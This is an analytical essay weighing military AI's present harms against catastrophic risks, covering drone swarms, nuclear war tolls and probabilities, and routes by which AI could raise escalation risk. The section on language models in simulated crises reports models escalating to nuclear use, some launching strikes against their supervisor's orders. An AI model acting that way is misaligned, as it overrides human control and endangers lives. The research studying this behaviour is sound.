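In an exchange with Aguirre's side, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, Bogosian argued that even an unprepared city would be a difficult target. A $100 microdrone had a range of only about 100 metres, he said, while consumer drones that could fly several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 km/h, drones released from one container would need half an hour to reach targets 10 kilometres away. The first explosions would raise the alarm. Most people would already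 be in buildings or vehicles, and the rest would only have to shelter until the batteries ran out. A city that expected such attacks could add covered pavements and defensive drones.

His opponent replied that Bogosian assumed attackers would progress slowly and defences would be ready at every vulnerable place. Experience since then supports each side on one point. Drones at the Ukrainian front now fly for kilometres, so range is less of an obstacle, although these models cost more than $100. Defences, however, have proved effective against long-range attacks. Russia's Shahed drones cost about $35,000 each and hit their targets less than 10% of the time, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*. The two sides agreed that terrorists are not the main worry. Bogosian thought no non-state group could order hundreds of thousands of killing machines, and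 his opponent worried more about small states that make or buy them.

A single swarm attack that kills a million people across several regions therefore still looks unlikely. Drone supply has grown so much that the main obstacles are now delivery and defence. A long war could reach that number more easily. OSW (2025) estimated that drones cause 70–80% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, and a war between larger powers with several times as many drones might kill a million people within a few years. Most would be soldiers, and the number who would have survived the same war without drones would be much smaller.

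Maas and colleagues leave open a few other possibilities, including swarms that carry chemical or biological weapons and governments that use swarms to massacre people in their own countries. Such a massacre seems the most worrying, because the government would already control the territory and the victims would have few defences. It could kill hundreds of thousands of people, although it would not meet the definition of a global catastrophe.

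### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The atomic bombs of August 1945 killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. Within twenty years, American planners expected tolls a thousand times larger. Maas and colleagues cite a 1955 war plan with an estimated 60 million Soviet deaths and a 1962 plan with 285 million deaths in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths once planners included fallout over neutral and allied countries.

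Most of these deaths are direct, from blast, heat, radiation and fallout. Nuclear states now have about 12,000 warheads, down from around 70,000 in 1986, but cities have grown, so a full-scale war could still directly kill hundreds of millions of people.

Estimates of billions of deaths depend on famine. Nuclear explosions over cities start fires, which can merge into a firestorm whose heat carries soot upwards. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but if the soot reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, sunlight warms it and lifts it further, and it can remain there for years. In the resulting nuclear winter, less sunlight reaches the ground, temperature and rainfall drop, and harvests fail in countries that no weapon has hit.

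In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the famine. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather to simulate crops and fisheries, and calculated how many calories each country would have. They assumed that countries had used up their stored food and international trade had stopped. They then estimated how many people would starve by the end of the second year if everyone else received just enough to live on. The table gives three of their six scenarios.

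| War | Weapons on cities | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | Famine deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

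In the smallest war modelled, famine kills about nine times as many people as the weapons do, and in the largest, about fifteen times as many. Some assumptions probably make these figures too high, because governments might share food, farmers could plant hardier crops, and a war aimed mainly at missile silos would burn fewer cities. Others make them too low, because the model leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages, which would reduce harvests even where the weather was tolerable.

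The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) simulated the fires themselves for a war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. They found that only about 0.2 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, instead of 5 million, and concluded that serious global cooling was very unlikely. Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little fuel for a firestorm to form and had stopped the simulation too early. Reisner's group answered that adding fuel did not change its conclusion. A later study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that either outcome was possible, depending on how densely the burning material was packed. The dispute is therefore largely about what is in the target cities and how it burns, which researchers can investigate.

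A larger war could still cause famine even if Reisner's result is correct. If the same 25-fold reduction applied to the war between the United States and Russia, about 6 million tonnes of soot would still reach the stratosphere. That is slightly more than in Xia's smallest scenario, where 255 million people starve. This calculation is rough because larger weapons and fires may send a different share of their soot into the stratosphere.

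In 2025, at the request of Congress, the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, which traces the effects of the explosions through fires, smoke and climate to ecosystems and society. The committee found large uncertainties throughout, including how much material would burn and how much soot would rise. It recommended more data and better modelling, and did not estimate a death toll. A funder should therefore not treat either 5 billion deaths or zero famine deaths as the scientific consensus.

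Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, argues that damage grows faster than the size of a war, so funders should concentrate on the largest wars. This is plausible at the lower end, since a few weapons used on a battlefield would not cause a worldwide famine and 100 on cities might. At the upper end, Xia's figures show deaths growing more slowly than the number of weapons. Going from 100 to 4,400 weapons is a 44-fold increase, but total deaths rise only about 20-fold, partly because fewer people are left to kill. The argument for focusing on the largest wars therefore depends more on the possibility that civilisation would never recover, which a two-year death toll leaves out.

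### How likely a nuclear war is

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this record rules out only high estimates of the annual risk. If the risk had been 10% every year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would have been about one in 5,000. At 1% it would have been 44%, and at 0.1% it would have been 92%. The record is therefore strong evidence against 10%, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one.

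The peaceful record is also subject to a selection effect. If nuclear wars usually killed everyone who could later count them, survivors could learn little from the absence of such wars. Ruhl does not consider this a strong objection, since many nuclear wars would leave survivors.

Near misses are further evidence of how likely nuclear war is. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Vasili Arkhipov refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo launch from a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov correctly suspected that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a scientific rocket for a Trident missile, and Boris Yeltsin decided not to retaliate.

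An analyst can turn such incidents into a probability by multiplying their frequency by the chance that each would have led to war. If there were three in 81 years, the risk was about 0.4% a year if each had a one-in-ten chance, and about 1.2% if each had a one-in-three chance. Neither input is reliable, because governments keep some incidents secret and nobody can test what a different officer would have done in 1983. The same incidents could also mean either that the world has been lucky or that its safeguards work. Martin Hellman, whom Ruhl cites, used past crises and the years the world has survived to estimate a risk of around 1% a year, with bounds of 0.1% and 10%.

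Other researchers combine existing estimates. Luisa Rodriguez averaged several and got 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. Ruhl added more estimates and got 0.986% using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to very high forecasts. The method can change the result a great deal. For two forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while Ruhl's method gives about 1%. His result is close to Rodriguez's, which is mildly reassuring, but the two share data because he started from her table.

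For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) to estimate the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5%, and the median superforecaster said 1%.

It is hard to say whether the experts' greater knowledge of nuclear weapons matters more here than the superforecasters' better accuracy on other questions. Forecasters normally improve by seeing how their predictions turn out, and, as Ruhl notes, events this rare give them almost nothing to learn from.

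### Converting between years and decades

A risk of 5% by 2045 may sound higher than a risk of 1% a year, but it is lower. If the annual probability *p* stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the probability *P* of at least one war in *T* years is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

The formula subtracts the chance of getting through every year without a war from one. An annual risk of 1% becomes 18% over 20 years and 63% over a century. Simply adding up the years works for short periods and small risks, but it would give 100% for the century. To convert in the other direction:

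*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

Over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045, the experts' 5% comes to about 0.24% a year and the superforecasters' 1% to about 0.05%. Both are compatible with an estimate of 1% a year for any nuclear war, because such a war could involve one or two weapons and kill far fewer than 10 million people. A funder who confuses the two events could misjudge the risk by a factor of twenty.

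The real risk rises in a crisis and falls afterwards, but this matters little over decades if the average is right. Uncertainty about the average matters more. Suppose a funder thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, which the formula converts to 64% over 20 years. But the 20-year risk is 2% in the first case and 88% in the second, so the correct average is 45%. Converting a single average therefore overstates the long-term risk when estimates of the annual risk differ widely.

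### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Most of these estimates predate a bad year for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, 2026). The war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal had obstructed efforts to extend it. In May, the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft to the most basic principles.

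New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty's expiry removed the limit but cost governments little information from inspections. The immediate effect on the chance of war may be small. Larger arsenals would take years to build, and they would affect how many people a war would kill as well as how likely it is.

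The nuclear powers are investing in deterrence. President Macron announced in March that France would enlarge its arsenal, the United States is expanding its missile defences under the Golden Dome programme, and China tested a missile over the Pacific in July. China's build-up also creates a problem that Cold War treaties did not have to address. A state with forces large enough to deter either of two rivals may be unable to deter both together, but if it builds enough for both, each rival has a reason to build more. Perry World House doubts that arms control designed for two superpowers can work for three.

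The brief war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 gives mixed evidence about the risk of nuclear war in South Asia. Within days, the fighting escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, which is rare between nuclear powers, but both countries stopped without using nuclear weapons. The war should probably raise estimates of how often such crises happen more than estimates of how often they end in nuclear war.

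None of these events has a measured effect on the probability of nuclear war. The forecasters surveyed in 2024 already knew when New START would expire, so raising their estimate sharply for it now would partly count the expiration twice.

### Low, middle and high cases

The following cases describe the baseline risk of wars that kill more than 10 million people.

| Case | Probability per year | Probability over 20 years | Deaths |
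|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05% | 1% | 30 million |
| Middle | 0.25% | 5% | 300 million |
| High | 1% | 18% | 5 billion |

The low and middle probabilities are close to the superforecasters' and experts' medians, converted to annual terms. The high one is the common estimate for any nuclear war, used on the pessimistic assumption that every such war would be large. It is still far below Hellman's upper bound.

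The low figure for deaths is roughly the direct toll of 100 small weapons on Indian and Pakistani cities, with no famine. The middle figure is close to the total for the same war with the famine that Xia and colleagues predict, and also to the direct toll of a war between the United States and Russia. A funder can therefore use it without deciding how much soot a war would produce. Deaths would reach the high figure only in a very large war that produced most of the soot in Xia's largest scenario. Aguirre assumed between 1 and 7 billion deaths in the first year, and even his lowest number is more than three times the middle figure.

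The rows don't show every possible combination of death toll and probability. Combining the high toll with the high probability needs particular care, because only some nuclear wars would be that large. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 4% chance, and experts 8%, that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. This comes to between 0.05% and 0.1% a year, even though a tenth of humanity is far fewer than 5 billion people. The bottom row therefore shows how extreme the results could become, and few forecasters would accept both of its numbers.

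## How much AI changes the risk of escalation and nuclear use

How much AI adds to the risk of a large nuclear war is the least certain number in the comparison, and a limited search found no published estimate of it. Maas and colleagues describe six routes from AI to nuclear use, but only qualitatively. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a survey of 85 experts in which a large majority expected technologies such as AI to make inadvertent nuclear escalation more likely, but this result doesn't show how much more likely. Anyone who needs a number has to build it from smaller estimates, most of which are also guesses.

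### A chain from crisis to war

Most accidental routes to nuclear war go through the same steps. Two nuclear powers enter a crisis, and at least one of them uses AI to judge what the other is doing. The AI misleads its users or hurries them, nobody corrects the mistake in time, and a large nuclear war follows. AI may also prevent some mistakes that people would have made without it. The yearly AI contribution is then:

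*d* = *c* × *a* × (*m* × *u* − *s*) × *w*

Here *c* is the number of serious crises per year and *a* is the share of them in which AI plays a part in warning, intelligence or planning. In those crises, *m* is the chance that AI misleads or rushes the people in charge, *u* is the chance that nobody catches the mistake, and *s* is the chance that AI prevents a serious mistake. Finally, *w* is the chance that a serious uncorrected mistake ends in a large nuclear war.

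Suppose a serious crisis occurs every five years, governments use AI in half of them, and it misleads its users in one in ten of those. Suppose also that people miss a fifth of these mistakes and that one in twenty uncorrected mistakes leads to a large war. If AI prevents no mistakes, *d* is 0.01% a year. If it prevents a serious mistake in 2% of the crises where governments use it, *d* is zero, and at 3% it is −0.005% a year. The sign of *d* therefore depends on whether AI causes uncorrected mistakes more often than it prevents them. Both rates are small in this example, and nobody has measured either.

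There is little evidence for the inputs. The number of crises depends on what counts as one. The 2025 war between India and Pakistan surely does, but a tense encounter between two warships might not. There is slightly more evidence for *u*. A person stopped the process in each of the near misses of 1962, 1983 and 1995. Adding one success and one failure to that record, a common rule for small samples, puts *u* at one in five. But none of those people was looking at the output of modern AI, and a list of near misses by definition excludes any case in which nobody caught the error.

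Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. If *m* × *u* and the other inputs depend on five guesses, each of which could be three times too high or too low, *d* could be off by a factor of 243. The five are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, and if their errors are independent, a factor of about twelve either way is more realistic.

Treating the inputs as independent causes a different problem. Time pressure makes mistakes both more common and harder to catch, so multiplying average probabilities will understate the danger. For example, in the slower half of crises, there might be a 2% chance that AI misleads people and a 5% chance that they miss the mistake. In the faster half, the chances might be 18% and 35%. The averages are 10% and 20%, which multiply to 2%, but an uncorrected mistake would occur in 3.2% of crises.

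### The six routes

Maas and colleagues distinguish several ways a war could begin. In intentional escalation, a government knowingly escalates because it expects to gain. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on wrong information. Accidental escalation happens without a properly informed decision to launch, for instance because machines and their operators fail together. In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two nuclear powers against each other by interfering with their command systems.

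AI would raise the risk of nuclear use most directly if it could authorise a launch, or choose the targets after a human ordered one. The Soviet Union built a system close to this, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker, so a person would still have made the final decision.

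Maas and colleagues saw little interest in Washington or Beijing in automating launches, and several nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control. Automation is also technically difficult because engineers have few reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train a system on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is less reassuring, because it argues that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It grants that delegating the launch decision to AI could also make that decision more rational. In terms of the chain, full automation is so dangerous because nobody is left to do what Petrov did, so *u* approaches one.

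**Pressure on human decisions.** AI can raise the risk of nuclear use even if it is not part of the launch system. If it speeds up a conventional war, leaders have less time to work out what is happening before they must respond. A government may also act early because it believes its rival's AI can find and destroy its missiles within minutes, whether or not the software works. This makes *a* hard to define, because a crisis could escalate over a system that nobody has deployed.

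Armed forces that keep AI out of nuclear command may still depend on it in the electricity grid, the computers that supply intelligence, or the vehicles that carry and guard warheads. A fault in one of these systems can spread to others. Before the Minab strike, an outdated database entry reached a target list through a different system, and a similar error about a missile base could do far more damage. Reviews of nuclear systems could easily miss such dependencies because the software belongs to another department and has another purpose.

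AI makes it easier to fabricate evidence and to flood leaders with it. Maas and colleagues cite work by Marina Favaro, who groups the effects of new technologies on information under four verbs: distort, compress, thwart and illuminate. The last covers technologies that make a situation clearer. A third party could use forged evidence to provoke a catalytic war, but the forgery would have to stay believable when checked against what a nuclear state's own satellites and agents report. The danger is probably greatest when the public demands a response before analysts have finished checking.

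Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command systems, even those that contain no AI. Some states use the same satellites and communications for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on the conventional side may look like preparation for a nuclear strike. In 2023, Maas and colleagues knew of no state that systematically used AI-enabled cyber weapons, but that judgement is now three years old. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before an enemy does.

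Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) that tested how people behave when they can exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command. The players were military officers, officials and academics. Many who had such an exploit used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with an exploit launched a nuclear attack. This result is worrying, but the games did not test how much AI increases the supply of such exploits, and that figure is needed to estimate AI's contribution to the risk.

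**Threats to nuclear forces.** Deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Cheap naval drones and better analysis of sensor data could help a state follow its rival's submarines, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the same concern about land-based missiles and warheads. The stronger side might then see a first strike as feasible. The weaker side, fearing this, might disperse its forces, put them on higher alert or plan to launch sooner. Drones that loiter near nuclear forces could provoke the same fear even if their owner only wants to watch.

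But finding every submarine is much harder than finding one. If a rival has an independent 90% chance of locating each of a country's five submarines at sea, its chance of locating all five is 59%. A single survivor could still destroy many cities. A calm government would not attack on those odds, so the greater danger is that a frightened government will overestimate what its enemy can do.

Automated launch would be the most dangerous of these routes if a state adopted it, but governments have rejected it more clearly than the others. Pressure on decisions and threats to nuclear forces deserve more weight for now, because they can arise from conventional programmes that armed forces are already expanding.

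### Clashes between autonomous systems

Rival machines could also start a fight before anyone intervenes. For example, two navies' drones might be following each other through disputed waters when one drone's software classifies a close approach as an attack and fires. The other side's drones could then fire back under their own rules and call in support, some of which might hit a crewed ship. The officers responsible would learn of the fight only after people had died, even though every machine had operated as programmed.

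Schwartz and Horowitz compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the damage from a nuclear strike could not be undone. The comparison holds for the first minutes of a clash, but not for the whole path to nuclear war. As long as people control nuclear weapons, drones fighting each other can create a crisis but cannot launch a nuclear missile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore attributes the danger to how automated systems combine with human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond.

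AI could raise the risk of nuclear war more by causing a few additional crises than by making errors in crises that would have happened anyway. The middle baseline is a 0.25% chance of a large nuclear war each year. If all nuclear wars start in crises, and there is one crisis every five years, each crisis carries a 1.25% chance of a large nuclear war. If clashes between machines caused one more such crisis every twenty years, they would add about 0.06 percentage points to the yearly risk, six times the result of the chain above. This estimate is probably too high, because a skirmish between drones would usually be milder than an average crisis between nuclear powers.

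The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, knew of no war that had started by accident, though they found cases of unintended escalation before and during wars. Governments that blunder into a fight usually have strong reasons to stop. But they need time and a way to communicate to do so, and a fast exchange between machines uses up that time.

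### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play governments in a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let models choose actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated at first, peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. The 2026 paper also cites a 2025 study of 12 newer models in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger.

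*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among advisers or simply asked for a decision. The models also failed to reflect differences in the backgrounds of the players they represented. Comparing models with people is valuable because a model that escalates in 20% of games adds no risk if human players would have escalated in 30%.

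In the most detailed experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns, and each model played one of those games against a copy of itself. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

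On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and then predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each option a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions. Once a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would move it one to three steps further up the escalation ladder. The opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

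The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level or went beyond it.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Limited nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Signalling means steps such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration or moving them forward. Both sides did at least this much in 95% of games, and a game counts even if nobody fires a weapon. The share of games in which at least one side reached limited nuclear use or went higher also happens to be 95%.

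This other 95% is closer to a count of nuclear use, but it may be too high because two of the options above limited use are threats. One targets major cities and demands surrender, and the other is a final warning. Payne reports three occasions when a side threatened a strategic attack before either had used a nuclear weapon, so a game could be counted without a nuclear explosion. At least one side reached the level of a strategic threat in 76% of games.

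Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose the final warning and a campaign of several tactical strikes, respectively, and accidents turned both into full war. Because the table includes the results of accidents, some crossings of lower thresholds may also have been unintended.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different stories, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was returning forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of all actions. Opponents reduced their own level of escalation after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

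The game's rules help explain why the models escalated so far. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the models were also told that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that whoever struck first would probably survive. Escalating was therefore a reasonable way to follow the instructions. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. This is good evidence that the instructions did not determine everything, but it does not show how much less the models would have escalated under other rules. The study also had no human players for comparison.

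### From simulated leaders to real command systems

In all these experiments, language models made choices that presidents make in reality, and Payne notes that nobody proposes to let the models decide on nuclear use. A real warning system would use AI to sort radar and satellite data. Decision-support systems would produce assessments for officers who can question them and consult others, and who know that their families would die in a nuclear war. The 95% figure therefore cannot be used as the probability of any step toward nuclear use.

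The models' predictions are more relevant, because decision-support systems could plausibly be used to forecast what an enemy will do. Claude underestimated its opponent's next action by at least 200 points on Payne's 1,000-point scale in 6% of its predictions, Gemini in 8% and GPT-5.2 in 11%. On that scale, 175 points separate moving tactical nuclear weapons forward from threatening to use them. In one game, Gemini flagged that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real attack, predicted another threat anyway, and lost to a nuclear strike. These error rates suggest that one in ten is not an absurd guess for *m*. But they come from games between models, and human leaders may be easier or harder to predict.

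GPT-5.2's change under deadlines also matters for testing military software. An armed force that tested the model only in crises without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious. One contrary case is enough to show that such a test is inadequate, so the small number of games weakens this finding less than it weakens the percentages. Newer models will replace all three, but they will also need to be tested under time pressure.

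There is one real case of software contributing to a nuclear scare. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selective data that fitted their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to the alarm of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during NATO's Able Archer exercise. VRYAN was primitive, but the same mistake is just as easy to make with modern AI. No war followed, so the case supports a value above zero for *m* but provides little evidence about *w*.

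### Whether automated threats work

A government might automate its nuclear forces to frighten others. This resembles a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine likewise gives up the chance to back down. If this makes threats more effective, states have a reason to take the most dangerous of the six routes.

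Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with British citizens and Members of Parliament. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. The first version of the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In a later version, he threatened a nuclear attack and either kept the decision to launch for himself or announced that an AI system would launch automatically. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning, and said whether they would support defying it.

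Among 800 citizens in the first study, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points, and of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, compared with the threat that Putin controlled. The share who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. A second study with about 1,060 citizens removed the sentence saying a computer would make the final decision. Automated threats still seemed more credible, but their effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

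The 117 MPs reacted differently. On average, they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5% after the ordinary nuclear threat and 39.1% after the automated one, not a meaningful difference. They also didn't think an accident was significantly more likely. But their support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

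Judging by these results, the temptation to automate appears modest. The politicians did not find the automated threat more believable, and their views matter more than the public's in such a crisis. The scenario also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving to the enemy that the system is on without revealing how to disable it. Participants read that British and American intelligence had already confirmed that it was on. Even a threat that works has an uncertain effect on the risk of war, because it may end one crisis sooner but encourage the government that made it to start another.

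### How AI could reduce the risk

The strongest argument that AI could make nuclear war less likely is that it could improve early warning. AI can go through far more sensor data than people can in the few minutes available. Better analysis would reduce the number of false alarms that reach leaders. It would also make a real attack harder to hide, so a surprise attack would be less tempting.

Whether a more accurate warning system reduces the risk depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a system produces one serious false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack that year is 0.25%. An alarm then has about a one in 400 chance of being real, so an officer has good reason to doubt it. If AI cuts false alarms to one every ten years, the next alarm has about a one in 40 chance of being real. The officer should take it more seriously, and automation bias may make the officer trust it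 even more. Because false alarms are now a tenth as frequent, the risk rises if officers become more than ten times as likely to act on each one, and falls if the increase is smaller.

Horowitz and his co-authors point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power stations safer. Engineers in those industries can learn from long experience of normal operation and from accidents, whereas nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train a warning system on. Even in aviation, an automated flight-control system contributed to the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. The comparison supports using AI to check warning data more than trusting it to interpret an event unlike any in its training data.

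AI could also help inspectors verify arms control agreements by searching satellite images for weapons factories and missile deployments. This would make it easier for governments that distrust each other to negotiate treaties. But militaries can use the same software to target missile launchers, so it may also threaten the forces that make retaliation possible.

A few writers go further and defend automatic retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, argued in 2019 that fast and stealthy weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States might need its own version of Dead Hand. A president who was certain of retaliation would have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning, but this benefit disappears if the automatic system itself mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Nearly all scholars, including those optimistic about AI, consider the risk of removing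 people from the decision too great.

Governments currently seem to be doing little nuclear AI work, whether harmful or helpful. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts who wrote about the subject in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is good evidence that AI will not add much to nuclear risk through automated launch in the near future. It is weaker evidence that AI will not add to the risk through time pressure or bad intelligence, because intelligence and planning tools would also shape what a president hears in a crisis that began with conventional fighting.

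Political decisions probably affect nuclear risk much more than any software does. Leaders decide whether to invade a neighbour, how far to support an ally and when to accept a loss, and these choices largely determine both *c* and *w*. This limits how much of the risk one can reasonably attribute to AI. AI still accounts for some of it, because a leader who wants to avoid war can act on a false report.

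Machines could calm a crisis if governments lose drones instead of soldiers, because, as Bogosian argues, they may feel less pressure to retaliate. But governments also have less to lose by sending machines close to a rival's forces, which could lead to more incidents. If removing crews halved the chance that an incident would lead to war, twice as many incidents would cancel the gain. Nobody has reliable data on how much removing crews would change either that chance or the number of incidents.

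### A range for the AI contribution

The range for AI's contribution to the risk should include negative values, because AI could still turn out to prevent more mistakes than it causes. These limits assume that half of the baseline risk comes from false alarms, misreadings and haste, and that AI has little effect on the rest. With the middle baseline of 0.25% a year, AI then affects a risk of 0.125% a year. If better warning and analysis reduced this by 40%, AI's contribution would be −0.05 percentage points a year. If faster decisions, bad intelligence and additional crises increased it by 80%, the contribution would be +0.1 points.

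The chain at the start gave an increase of 0.01 percentage points per year, or 4% of the middle baseline. That can serve as a central test value for AI's average contribution over the next twenty years. It would fit a contribution that is close to zero today and rises steadily to 0.02 points by the end of that period. The table applies the same proportions to the other baselines, with all changes in percentage points per year.

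| Baseline per year | Large reduction (−20%) | No effect | Small increase (+4%) | Large increase (+40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | −0.01 | 0 | +0.002 | +0.02 |
| 0.25% | −0.05 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.1 |
| 1% | −0.2 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.4 |

These limits are judgements, and the truth could lie outside them. For AI to double the total risk, it would have to triple the part that comes from error and haste, or make a first strike look attractive to a government that would otherwise not consider one. Reliable tracking of submarines or a nuclear state's decision to automate its launches might do that. There is no public evidence of either.

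The central estimate is a small increase in risk rather than zero because the risks and benefits are likely to come from different kinds of military work. The risks come from faster planning and targeting, which are part of conventional programmes that armed forces are already expanding. The main benefits require careful work on early warning and nuclear command, where the Pentagon is currently doing little. This is a weak reason, and a funder who used zero as the central estimate would not be making an obvious mistake.

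Adding AI's effect to the two lower baselines could also count it twice, because some of the forecasters behind them probably allowed for military AI already. If the experts' figure of about 0.25% a year included a 40% increase from AI, the baseline without AI would be about 0.18%. Adding another 40% to the 0.25% would then overstate both AI's contribution and the total risk.

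## Comparing the two by expected deaths

The break-even formula *d* = *H* / *N* compares one year of present harm with one year of nuclear risk. But forecasters mostly give the risk over several decades, and writers on military AI often express AI's effect as a proportion, so a longer version of the formula is easier to use.

Suppose present harm causes *H* counterfactual deaths a year for *T* years. Let *p* be the baseline risk of a large nuclear war over the same period, *r* the relative rise in that risk due to AI, and *M* the number of people the war would kill (the *N* of the shorter formula). An *r* of 10% turns a baseline risk of 5% into 5.5%, not 15%. AI then adds *p* × *r* × *M* expected deaths, which equals the present toll when:

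*r* = *HT* / (*pM*)

NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, describes the same method for policy benefits that economists can't quantify. Here *r* is the hardest quantity to measure, so a funder can ask whether its real value is likely to be above or below the break-even value.

### How far the answer can move

The table works through two cases over 30 years. The inputs are illustrations, chosen to favour opposite answers.

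| | Favours catastrophe | Favours present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Present deaths per year (*H*) | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Baseline risk over 30 years (*p*) | 10% | 1% |
| Deaths in the war (*M*) | 4 billion | 100 million |
| Present deaths over 30 years (*HT*) | 30,000 | 600,000 |
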